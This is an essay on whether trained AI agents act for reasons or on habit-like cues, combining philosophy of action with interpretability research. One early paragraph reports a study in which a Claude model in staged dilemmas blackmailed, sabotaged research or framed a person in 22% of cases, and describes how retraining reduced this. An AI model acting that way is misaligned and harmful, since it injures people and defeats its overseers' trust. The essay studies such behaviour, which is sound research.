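# Whether learned agents act on reasons or on habit-like heuristics

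## Reasons, habits and learned agents

A person can do the right thing because of what makes it right, or because a familiar situation sets off a familiar response. In philosophy, someone acts for a reason when a consideration in favour of an action leads them to perform it. Psychologists define a habit as a learned response that a cue triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. The same contrast applies to learned agents, which are systems that learn to choose actions through training, such as game-playing programs and chatbots that use tools. Researchers disagree over whether such systems ever act for reasons and what would count as evidence.

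Suppose two question-answering systems both answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" The first does so because the question is about which country the city is in, and Paris is in France. The second has processed thousands of questions with the same grammatical shape, nearly all with a country for an answer, and that shape plus the word "Paris" is enough to produce "France". Both systems give the same answers to questions of this sort, so asking more of them won't distinguish the two. But they respond differently to "Where is Paris undefined?", which has no answer. The second system still answers "France" because it depends on the question's shape, while the first no longer does because it depends on the meaning.

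The Paris questions come from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) by Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, who deliberately produced something close to the shape-driven system. They further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples that linked pairs of names, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each kind of link had its own sentence pattern. The largest model scored 0.94 at completing the pairs in the training wording, and 0.93 when antonyms reversed the meaning of that wording. When the same pairs came in a pattern reserved for another kind of link, the score fell to 0.40. A model that had only linked "Paris" to "France" would not have dropped so far, so the model relied partly on the pattern. The pattern alone was not enough, since the score was 0.13 when it was filled with random words of the right grammatical class.

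The training sentences were deliberately vague about which link they expressed, so the pattern was the best clue. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to rely on such a cue, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training does so. The effect varied among models tested as their developers had released them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a foreign pattern lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 0.61 to 0.46, but lowered the score of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, only from 0.84 to 0.81.

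This matters for predicting how a system will behave outside its training conditions, because systems that behave alike within those conditions may behave differently elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained one copy of a small language model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical training on the preferences themselves. On new topics, they differed in ways no one could have predicted from their cheese answers alone. The affordability copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

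Conduct can fail to carry over in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in staged dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about ten thousand transcripts of an assistant declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% with transcripts in which the assistant more often reasoned about its ethics and values as it declined. This shows that two sets of examples with the same correct action can produce quite different dispositions, though not that the retrained model acts on the reasons it gives.

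### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses a woman who sees that the hall clock reads five and leaves for an appointment. The clock stopped the day before, but by luck it is five. In this case, "her reason for leaving" might mean three different things.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent notices it. If an agent needs to leave at five, the fact that it is five is a normative reason for her to leave. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which the agent acts. If she leaves because she believes it is five, her motivating reason is also that it is five. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action happened, including facts the agent is unaware of. If she read the time from a clock that had stopped at five, the fact that it had stopped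 there helps explain why she left.

If the true time were four o'clock, she would no longer have a normative reason to leave, but her motivating reason and the explanation of her leaving would stay the same. In the original case, her normative and motivating reasons have the same content and she does what she should. Many philosophers still deny that the time guided her, since she only got lucky, though others think that a fact can guide someone who does not strictly know it. She resembles the system that answers "France" in response to a sentence pattern, because both are right as long as what they respond to happens to agree with what matters.

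Explanatory reasons are common, and even a motion-sensitive light has one every time it switches on. Nobody disputes that some fact about a learned agent's training and input always explains its output. The dispute is over whether any such agent also has motivating reasons, and whether those ever coincide with the normative ones.

### How training produces a policy

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and numerical weights fix what the arithmetic does. Training adjusts the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard account of how this works for text. The network receives a stretch of writing, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token:

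P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into a usable assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

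Reward training, or reinforcement learning, needs no text to imitate. The system tries an action, a scoring procedure returns a number, and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more probable in similar situations. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) report that AlphaZero's developers thought its play improved as they removed human input.

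Both kinds of training leave behind a policy, a mapping π(*a* | *s*) from a situation *s* to the probability of each action *a*. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Some elementary mathematics shows why training can leave the difference between reason and cue open. For single-step choices, the average reward of a policy is

J(π) = Σ*ₛ* d(*s*) Σ*ₐ* π(*a* | *s*) r(*s*, *a*)

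where d(*s*) is how often situation *s* comes up in training and r(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* there. Situations that never come up have d(*s*) = 0 and drop out of the sum. Two policies that agree wherever d(*s*) is above zero therefore earn exactly the same reward, however they arrive at their choices and whatever they do elsewhere. The training algorithm may still reach one of them more easily than the other, but the reward gives it no ground for preferring either.

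Developers choose the architecture, the data and the scoring, but they don't write the resulting decision rule. Relatively generic learning algorithms, as Chai and Railton put it, produce the rule. It exists only as a very large set of weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a program. Nobody can infer it from the training objective either. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a model trained to predict the next token can do nothing except predict tokens. The argument confuses the objective that shaped a system with a description of what the system does. They are equally wary of inferring real competence from good test scores, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons.

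A language-model agent is a language model combined with a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The program adds each result to the text and calls the model again until the task is finished. People usually set the goal, and the agent works out the intermediate steps. Many current models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Because each new token depends on the tokens already written, this lets a model solve multi-step problems that it could not solve in a single pass. The chain of thought looks like a record of the agent's reasons, but it may not be accurate.

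### Finding information in a network and testing its use

Between input and output a network produces intermediate numbers, its activations, layer by layer. Interpretability researchers have several ways of working with them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information. But a flexible probe may learn the task by itself, or memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, which attach random labels to words. If a probe does well even on these, it is able to memorise labels. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear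 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the information may be present in a form that a simple linear probe cannot recover.

In activation patching, researchers run the same network on two different inputs. They copy some of the activations from one run, the donor, into the same layer of the other and let the computation continue. If the output moves towards the donor run's output, the copied activations influence the output.

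Ablation means removing a component or a piece of information from a network and measuring what the network can no longer do. Millière and Buckner cite work in which erasing information about singular and plural damaged a model's ability to match verbs to subjects. Removal does not always have such an effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which how easily a piece of information could be read from a network did not reliably indicate how much it mattered to the task.

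Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations, such as one that separates French text from English, to see whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the direction can affect the output, but this doesn't show whether the network relies on that direction without steering.

Researchers use patching, ablation and steering because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a feature may be easy to decode yet play no active part in what the model writes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrate this unusually clearly in a small vision network that counts black shapes in an image, with perfect accuracy for counts from one to ten. The network has a set of activations for each patch of the image and another set, the CLS token, from which it produces its final answer.

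In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy, but when Huang and Chang replaced that token with its counterpart from an image with a different count, the answer stayed the same. The swap changed the answer only in the final layers. Probes recovered the count poorly from the middle-layer activations of patches that contained shapes, but moving one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. By the final layers, a probe could read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

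Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the CLS token is inert because later layers may keep writing into it, so a transplanted value is lost. If that is right, the network does use the count, but not that copy at that depth, and a failed patch is evidence about only one place in the network. They checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images in a single small model. That is enough to show that information can be present without being used, but not to estimate how often this happens in a large language model.

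### Three questions that run together

The claim that a system "acts on reasons" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. Does its behaviour track reasons? A system is reasons-responsive if it acts differently when the reasons for and against an action change. Behavioural tests bear on this, among them the psychologist's test of making an outcome worthless and watching whether the action stops.
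2. Does the network represent those reasons? Some internal state has to carry information about the consideration that favours the action. Probes bear on this.
3. Does that representation control the output? Patching, ablation and steering bear on this.

The second and third questions correspond to what Millière and Buckner call the information condition and the use condition. Under most naturalistic theories, a state must meet both conditions to count as a representation. These theories also require an account of what the state is supposed to track, usually based on its history of selection or training, because otherwise the state could never misrepresent anything.

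Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the first two separately, for an agent that moves across a grid towards a goal. The agent's performance held up when the grid changed in ways that did not affect its difficulty. Probes found a coarse internal map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. This is encouraging, but it is only a correlation, because an agent that chose its moves by some other process could have the same map.

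It also matters what the network represents. A sentence pattern can be present in a network's activations and control its output. Such a network would easily pass a probe and an ablation test, but the tests would have found only a well-represented cue. The second question therefore has to be about the consideration that favours the output, and researchers must specify that consideration before they start probing.

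Wrong behaviour does not prove that a cue controlled it. Millière and Buckner describe a way to investigate a model that puts a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and shifting them to "singular" corrects the verb, then the model was probably using a false representation of number. Like the woman in the hall if the true time were four, the model acts wrongly, but its action depends on the right sort of consideration. Long before neural networks could be probed, philosophers were debating whether such dependence is enough for a motivating reason, or whether an agent must also take the consideration to favour what it does.

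## What it takes to act for a reason

Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price, even those too inexperienced to notice if he overcharged them. He does it because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Fairness is also a reason to charge that price, but it is not why he does so. Philosophers say he acts in accordance with that reason without acting for it.

A person can be motivated by a consideration that is a normative reason for their act without acting for that normative reason. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, gives the example of a more careful shopkeeper, who wants a reputation for goodness so badly that he studies what makes a price fair and always acts on it. The facts that make his prices right therefore motivate him, but he still cares only about the money. Requiring that fairness motivate him for its own sake,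 and not as a means to profit, would exclude this shopkeeper but not everyone who does the right thing by luck.

So the reason and the action must be connected in some further way. Philosophers have looked for this connection in what causes the action, what the agent could say about it, how the agent regards the reason, and what the agent would do if the reasons were different.

### A belief and a desire that cause the action

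In the early 1960s many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes of anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson with overturning that consensus. The paper opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson's account rests on what he calls a primary reason, and it has two conditions:

1. An agent's primary reason for an action, under a given description, consists of a pro-attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that this action, so described, has the property.
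2. The primary reason causes the action.

A pro-attitude is any favourable attitude, from a lifelong moral principle to a passing urge. Davidson's "primary reason" is a pair of mental states, a pro-attitude and a belief, whereas a motivating reason, as defined earlier, is the consideration the agent acts on. If a cook adds sage to a stew because it will improve the taste, that consideration is the motivating reason. The cook's desire for a tastier stew and belief that sage will improve the taste make up the primary reason.

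How we describe an action matters because the same action can fit several descriptions. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a prowler without knowing it. The desire for light gives them a reason to flip the switch but not to alert the prowler, although they did both in one movement.

Davidson adds the causal condition because people often have reasons they do not act on. Suppose a man who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of the poisoning, so that alone cannot settle which one he acted on. According to Davidson, he acted on the desire that caused the poisoning, though the man himself may be wrong about which one it was.

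An agent can meet these conditions without deliberating, provided that it has beliefs and attitudes from which it could have reasoned its way to the action. An observer can also attribute a reason to the agent without having a law that predicts the action. We can know that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows, and a reason is usually only one of several considerations that bear on a choice. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, also argues that an agent's reason need not explain why it chose one option over another. A woman who says she drove into town for a haircut has given her reason for the trip, even if she cannot say why she didn't take the train. An agent may therefore have acted for reasons even if an observer finds that those reasons don't single out its exact choice.

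Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief make sense of letting go, and they cause it, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, because the right mental states produce the right result in the wrong way.

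Some deviant causal chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a gunman's shot misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the agent's plan, which the stampede did not. Davidson was unsure whether this solves the external cases, and thought it could not solve the climber's case, where the chain goes wrong before the hand moves. Adding an intermediate desire to loosen the grip does not help either, because that desire might also loosen it by unnerving him. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. His two conditions are therefore necessary for acting for a reason but not sufficient.

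### An answer to the question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe approached the matter through a question that people ask about one another's actions. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense, a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, sets out three circumstances in which the question does not apply:

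- The agent does not know that she is doing the thing in question. Someone who sprays grass killer on her lawn, thinking it is weedkiller, can say why she is spraying the lawn but not why she is spraying grass killer on it.
- The movement is involuntary, like the jerk of the body that sometimes comes as one falls asleep.
- The answer gives only evidence or a cause. "I was startled" explains why someone knocked over a cup, but it was not a reason to knock it over.

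Anscombe holds that the question "Why?" still applies to an action when the agent answers "For no particular reason", just as the question of how much money is in your pocket still applies when the answer is "None". Singh concludes that acting intentionally is necessary but not sufficient for acting for a reason. On his reading, an agent acts for a reason only if she can give an answer that shows what made the action worthwhile from her point of view.

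Answers to the question "Why are you doing that?" often form a series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* retells Anscombe's example of a man working a pump. He is pumping to get water to a house, sending the water there to poison the people inside, and poisoning them to bring about a change of regime. The series ends when he names something he finds desirable in the whole plan, perhaps a better future.

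Citing a consideration is not enough to make it an agent's reason. Anscombe holds that someone who does one thing in order to bring about another must treat "but that won't bring it about" as incompatible with having that intention. If the man at the pump accepts that the water no longer reaches the house but keeps pumping exactly as before, he is no longer pumping in order to poison anyone. An observer can therefore check his stated reason by seeing whether he carries on unchanged after accepting this.

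If someone asks the climber why he let go, he can only say that he didn't mean to, or that his nerves gave way. That answer gives a cause, not a reason, so he did not act for a reason. We can settle his case by asking the question, without having to describe the correct causal chain. Anscombe thinks the problem of deviant chains is fatal to the causal view. As Singh explains, she thinks the problem comes from treating an action and its reason as separate things that some cause must join. For her, to give a motive is to interpret an action, so saying that a man's love of truth caused him to speak up really means that he spoke up out of love of truth.

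Davidson replies that interpreting an action leaves the "because" unexplained. Mercy and self-interest both make sense of the poisoning of Charles, and the poisoner may sincerely give the wrong one as the reason. A self-deceived shopkeeper might likewise say, sincerely but wrongly, that he charges the price because it is fair. This objection seems right as far as it goes. An agent's answer indicates what kind of explanation to look for and is good evidence of the reason, but it can be false, and something other than the answer has to make it false.

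An agent that cannot speak raises a different problem, because it cannot correct an onlooker's account of its reasons. For Anscombe, the word "intentional" belongs to a form of description of events, and she discusses intention in animals as well as people. An onlooker can say on a cat's behalf that it is crouching because it is stalking a bird, but he then needs some way to tell whether that answer is correct or only fits the cat's behavior.

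### Taking a consideration to be a reason

An agent can meet both of Davidson's conditions and see nothing worthwhile in what he does. Davidson allows that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without believing it worth doing. Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* treats such cases as the most serious problem for the belief-desire account. An addict may take a drug willingly, knowing that he has no good reason to. His desire and belief explain the action, but he does not act on anything he thinks favours it. Davidson later suggested that to desire something is to see it as desirable, but Schlosser replies that people commonly want things they do not value.

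Schlosser's alternative is that an agent acts for a reason only if she takes something to be a reason. In his account, someone who is deciding what to do takes a consideration R as a reason for an action A exactly when five conditions hold:

1. She believes that R is true, or it seems to her to be.
2. This disposes her to do A.
3. She is aware of being disposed in this way.
4. She is disposed to offer R as a reason for A when justifying or discussing the action, whether with others or alone.
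5. The disposition to offer R is a non-deviant cause of the disposition to do A.

An agent acts for a reason R if taking R as a reason non-deviantly causes an intention to do A, and that intention causes and guides the action. Schlosser also allows the disposition to offer R as a reason to cause the intention without any practical reasoning, so habitual actions can also be done for reasons.

These conditions deliberately leave out a belief that R favours A, because people usually reason with considerations without thinking about whether they are reasons. Someone who sees dark clouds and picks up an umbrella seldom thinks "the clouds count in favour of the umbrella". But it is not enough for R to come to mind. Schlosser imagines George, who picked up racist attitudes in childhood. Racist considerations occur to him when he is deciding what to do, and he is even disposed to assent to them,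 but he rejects them on reflection and does not take them as reasons. If he were also disposed to use them to justify what he did, it would be hard to deny that he took them as reasons.

Being disposed to offer a reason is not enough by itself either. A person may offer a socially acceptable reason that plays no part in her own decisions. On Schlosser's account, a shopkeeper who talks to his customers about fairness is not acting for that reason if his readiness to give it does not explain his prices.

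In "What Is Inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian places a similar condition on reasoning from premises to a conclusion. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. This excludes someone whose belief in the premises merely causes a belief in the conclusion, as a knock on the head might. The condition may also lead to a regress.

If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just a further belief, the thinker still has to get from the premises and that belief to the conclusion. If that step is another inference, she must also believe that this enlarged set supports the conclusion, and so on without end. The same regress arises for actions. If clouds can be my reason for taking an umbrella only because I believe they favour taking it, and I can use that belief only by taking it as a further reason, the regress never ends and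 I never take the umbrella.

To stop the regress, a consideration must at some point move the agent without a further belief about its support. Schlosser's dispositions allow this, because an agent who is disposed to act on the clouds does not have to reason from that disposition as a premise. But the account then depends on causes again, and those causes must be non-deviant. The climber might be disposed to say that letting go would save his life, and this disposition might unnerve him. Schlosser argues elsewhere that a causal chain is non-deviant if each of its links manifests a "rationalizing disposition". Trembling hands presumably do not manifest one. The main question this defence leaves open is whether anyone can explain what makes a disposition rationalising without already relying on the idea of acting for a reason.

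The account also seems to demand too much of agents who cannot explain themselves, since a three-year-old can hardly offer justifications and an animal can't offer any. Schlosser grants that mental states can both explain and rationalise what such agents do, and that they can act for good reasons in the sense of choosing means that suit their ends. He distinguishes this from adults' more robust ability to regard themselves as justified. He doesn't mind which of these abilities is called "acting for reasons", as long as people accept that the difference is real.

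Safaei gives less weight to what an agent can say. Most children, and some adults, lack the concept of a normative reason, yet they can respond to reasons and deserve credit for doing the right thing. He also imagines a scientist who prevents someone from ever forming a belief about what she ought to do. It seems implausible that this would stop her from doing what she has reason to do. These arguments count strongly against requiring a belief about reasons, but less strongly against Schlosser, who requires only a disposition to offer the consideration itself.

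### A mechanism that responds to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask when people are morally responsible for their actions. Their answer concerns the mechanism that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and what would happen if the reasons were different. A mechanism is receptive to reasons if it enables the agent to recognise them, and reactive if it leads the agent to choose and act on the reasons recognised.

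They consider the mechanism and not the whole agent because of a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous. A woman drives a friend to work because the friend would otherwise be late. Without her knowledge, someone has fitted her brain with a device that would have made her drive if she had hesitated. She doesn't hesitate, and the device does nothing. She could not have done otherwise, but she seems to act for a reason as fully as anyone does. So Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, her own deliberation, and vary the reasons. This gives three grades of responsiveness:

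- **Strong:** if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism operated, the agent would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise.
- **Weak:** there is at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise because of it.
- **Moderate:** the same mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons but need only be weakly reactive. The agent recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, which includes some moral reasons, and in at least one possible situation acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

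Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate responsiveness as the condition for responsibility. Strong responsiveness is too demanding, since it excludes anyone who stays for another drink while knowing that she should go home. Weak responsiveness would let in a man who would decline a concert ticket at £1,000 because of the price but would see no objection to paying £2,000. That is too lenient, because although he responds to the price in one situation, his responses don't show a coherent understanding of when a high price is a reason not to buy.

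Even this standard may be too lenient about action. Alfred Mele describes a man so afraid of open spaces that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He recognises many good reasons to leave but would act on only one of them. Fischer and Ravizza reply that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any, but that is hard to believe in this man's case.

The climber fails the test if nervous trembling is the mechanism. His grip would loosen even if he had overwhelming reason to hold on, and a stronger reason might make his hands shake more. He might pass if one counts his whole psychology as the mechanism, since he weighs reasons well in calmer moments. The verdict depends on how finely one divides mechanisms, and Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, counts the difficulty of dividing them among the problems for views of this type. Agents who can't state their reasons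 are less of a problem, because they need to respond to reasons in the right pattern but don't need to describe it.

These grades don't establish which reason an agent acts on. The shopkeeper understands fairness, recognises many reasons, and would change his prices if there were sufficient reason to. He is moderately responsive and therefore responsible for what he charges, but he may not charge it because it is fair. To find out, an observer must vary one reason at a time, for example by sending in a stranger who will never return and has no one to complain to. If the shopkeeper charges the stranger more, he was keeping his prices fair for the sake of profit.

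### Why the match must not be an accident

The lucky cases lack a secure link between what the agent does and what there is reason to do. The usual account of this link, which Heering calls modalist, requires the reason and the action to match across a range of possible situations, as in Fischer and Ravizza's grades. Heering proposes instead that the match between two facts is no accident if and only if a single unified explanation covers both. An explanation is unified if it cannot be divided into independent explanations of each fact.

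A woman leaves on time, at five o'clock, because a stopped clock happens to be right. The passage of the day explains why it is five, while a fault the day before explains why the clock shows five and why she leaves. Because these explanations are unrelated, she is right by accident. If the clock had been working, the passage of the day would have moved its hands and so explained both the time and her leaving. Similarly, Heering argues that an action responds to a reason if and only if the reason rationally explains the action in a way that cannot be split into independent parts.

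Heering's view and the modalist's differ over the driver with the device in her brain. A modalist has to find a principled way to ignore the situations in which the device takes over. On Heering's view, the friend's need explains why the driver drove, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Heering's view has the advantage of avoiding the modalist's problem, but it gives an observer less evidence to use. Nobody can see an explanation directly, so changing the reasons and watching what happens is still one of the best ways to find out which explanation is true, even if the changes don't make it true.

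Safaei discusses a harder case from Paulina Sliwa. Jean's friend has missed the bus to an important meeting, and Jean gives her a lift purely to spare her embarrassment. This is what Jean has most reason to do, and she has no ulterior motive. But on another day she might give the lift even if there were a weightier reason against it. Her concern for her friend explains why she gives the lift, while the absence of a weightier reason against it explains why it is the right choice overall. On Heering's test, these explanations are independent. Jean may well respond to her friend's need, but she doesn't respond to the fact that it outweighs everything else.

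Safaei draws on Errol Lord's proposal that, for an agent to act for a reason, the consideration must explain the action in virtue of being a reason for it. For Lord, this happens when the action manifests the agent's knowledge of how to use that reason. An agent can have this know-how without judging her own performance correctly. A baker can make the best pie in the world while thinking it one of the worst, and a person can respond correctly to every reason she has while accusing herself of neglecting her duty. An agent who can't state a reason can therefore still act for it.

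Requiring a unified explanation does not by itself exclude the shopkeeper. Suppose that every dishonest sale in his town comes to light. Fair prices please the customers, pleased customers return, and he charges whatever brings them back. The fairness of his prices then explains why he charges them, through a single chain, and it is no accident that they are fair. The requirement that the explanation be a rational one of the right kind does exclude him, because he uses facts about fairness only as a guide to profit. Anyone who adopts Heering's proposal must say what this kind is, much as Davidson had to say which causal chains were the right ones.

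The evidence that a person, an animal or a trained network acted for a reason would be different under each of these accounts, and in each case an investigator could mistake something else for it.

| Account | What an observer would have to find | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A cause: a belief and a pro-attitude that produced the action in the right way | A belief and a pro-attitude that the agent had but did not act on, or that worked through nerves |
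| Anscombe | An answer: a reply to "Why?" that shows the point of the action for the agent | A sincere or respectable reply that played no part in the action |
| Schlosser | A representation of favouring: a consideration that moves the agent and that the agent is disposed to offer in justification | A thought that comes to mind but that the agent rejects |
| Fischer and Ravizza | A pattern across counterfactual cases: the same mechanism yields different actions when the reasons change | Sensitivity to something that usually accompanies the reason, such as profit |
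| Heering | A unified rational explanation that covers both the reason and the action | Two independent processes that happen to agree |

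## Habit, impulse and heuristic, and how far they exclude reasons

When the car in front slows down, a driver usually brakes before she has had time to think. People do many things without thinking, and may later say that they acted out of habit, on impulse or by a rule of thumb. Each of these explanations can seem to rule out that they acted for a reason. The three terms mean different things, so whether each explanation does rule this out depends on what its term means.

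### Calm habits, new impulses and chosen rules

*An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) illustrates the psychologist's sense of habit with someone who runs at nine every morning. Once she has the habit, she reaches for her running shoes when the clock shows nine, and she may do so even if she badly injured her knee the day before. *What is habit and how can it be used to change* (Gardner, 2024) distinguishes the habit, an association between cue and response, from the behaviour it prompts.

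In everyday use, "habit" covers anything a person usually does. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts this sense with habit as a process in which a stimulus produces the action. A cyclist who checks the traffic each morning and always chooses the same route has a habit only in the everyday sense.

Philosophers often use the word "habit" more widely than psychologists do. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, reserves it for ways of acting that people acquire by repeatedly choosing them. Someone who acts from such a habit has not deliberated about the action's merits on that occasion, but may still choose it. Absent-mindedly probing a gap in one's teeth with the tongue does not count, because it need never have involved a choice. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, counts behaviour as habitual if it is repeated, automatic and under the agent's control.

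An impulse is an occurrent push towards an action that does not depend on weighing what favours it, and it needs no history of repetition. Owens imagines a man who craves sawdust and eats it, though he expects neither pleasure nor relief, and he could feel this craving for the first time today. Some writers also call habits impulsive. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, report that Douskos uses "impulsivity" for the tendency to respond to a familiar situation in a practised way. They add that such a response can be slow and gentle, like a habit of gazing up at the ceiling on visits to churches. This habit involves no urge, so it is not an impulse in the sense defined here.

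A heuristic is a rule that uses a few features of a situation to pick an output without working out the consequences. Suppose an investor reads about how badly people predict the markets and decides, after some thought, to split her savings equally among the funds on offer. The first time she applies this rule, she acts from neither habit nor impulse. After twenty years she may apply it without thinking, and the heuristic will have also become a habit.

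### The argument that habit excludes reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as widely accepted that people typically perform intentional actions for reasons. If they do not act for reasons when they act from habit, then either much of daily life is not intentional or this connection is looser than most philosophers think. The argument that they do not has three premises:

1. A cue triggers habitual action.
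2. If a cue triggers an action, the considerations that favour the action do not guide it.
3. An agent acts for a reason only if a consideration that favours the action guides it.

Therefore, an agent who acts from habit does not act for a reason.

Kalis and Ometto repeat a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. Marching in formation was part of being a good soldier at their home base, but in Cuba it threatened to give them away. If the same cue produced the marching in both places, the soldiers would have marched at home whether or not there was any point in it, so the point of marching doesn't seem to have guided them there either.

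The first premise is true of habits as psychologists define them, but a cue rarely controls everything about an action. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips, in which people do what they usually do when they meant to do something else. They found that habitual responses become active regardless of a person's goals, but that people can perform them while pursuing a goal. Bermúdez and Felletti give the example of a driver who uses her driving habits to reach a restaurant she has never visited. She changes gear and checks her mirrors out of habit, while her goal determines where she goes.

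Owens describes habitual actions that look even less like responses to a trigger. Chris, who has always worn trunks to swim, arrives at a beach where most people are naked. He considers joining them, thinks "I don't go naked in public", and keeps his trunks on. Sarah meets an author who asks what she thought of a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him and won't help her career, but she thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him tactfully that she had reservations. Both make a choice, but Owens denies that they act for reasons, because neither sees any good in the particular action or weighs it against the alternative. Rejecting the first premise therefore does not show that habitual action is action for a reason.

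### The driver who would not brake for nothing

The second premise is the weakest. When brake lights come on ahead, the driver's foot goes to the pedal, a movement that years of practice have tied to that cue. But she does not brake for the lights of a car parked at the kerb, and on ice she presses more gently. The danger of a collision is the reason to brake, and her response follows that danger, which the lights indicate. When she is a passenger, she may press her foot to the floor although there is no pedal. The same cue sets off much the same movement in both seats, but the movement depends on serving a purpose only when she is driving.

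One could object that the driver has merely learned a longer list of cues, including ice and parked cars. Her response to a reason she has never met on the road would help to test this. Suppose a passenger tells her that the van behind has faulty brakes. If she now slows earlier and more gently, without thinking about it each time, a list of practised cues explains her behaviour poorly.

Peter Railton's work on fluent agency concerns people who act smoothly from practice, without deliberating. As Kalis and Ometto report his view, jazz improvisers, basketball players and skilled drivers act for reasons if the unconscious processes behind their actions respond aptly to a consideration "as such". Nomy Arpaly similarly allows that an agent can act from an awareness of what is good about an action, even if she cannot bring that awareness into her deliberation at the time.

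Kalis and Ometto raise two objections to this approach. First, they ask what justifies positing unconscious beliefs and intentions in just those cases we would like to call intentional. The driver example suggests an answer, since different theories of what moves her predict different behaviour when the reasons change. The second objection is harder to answer. Philosophers who want to exclude deviant causal chains, such as the one in which a climber's nerves loosen his grip, usually require the agent to reason practically or to endorse her reasons, and Railton's fluent agents do neither. The driver's braking varies with the reasons for it, whereas the climber's trembling does not vary with the reasons for letting go. This difference separates the two cases but does not provide a general account of the right kind of chain.

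Kalis and Ometto prefer Anscombe's approach, on which an agent's awareness of her reason need not come before the action or occupy her attention during it. The runner who reaches for her shoes knows, without observing herself, that she is reaching for them in order to run. If she suddenly remembers her knee, she is surprised that she can't run today, not that she was reaching for her shoes. Anscombe's own test fits the case well. If the runner puts the shoes back once she accepts that she won't be running, she was reaching for them in order to run. If she accepts this and still laces them up, she has either some other reason or none.

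### Control without a reason for the act

Pollard accepts that people acting from habit often do not act for reasons, but he denies that this makes their actions irrational. He thinks philosophers after Davidson wrongly took action that follows deliberation as the only model of rational action. A habit differs from a reflex because a person can override it, for a good reason or on a whim. A British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais cannot escape blame by saying that it is her habit, but nobody would blame her for kicking when a doctor taps her knee.

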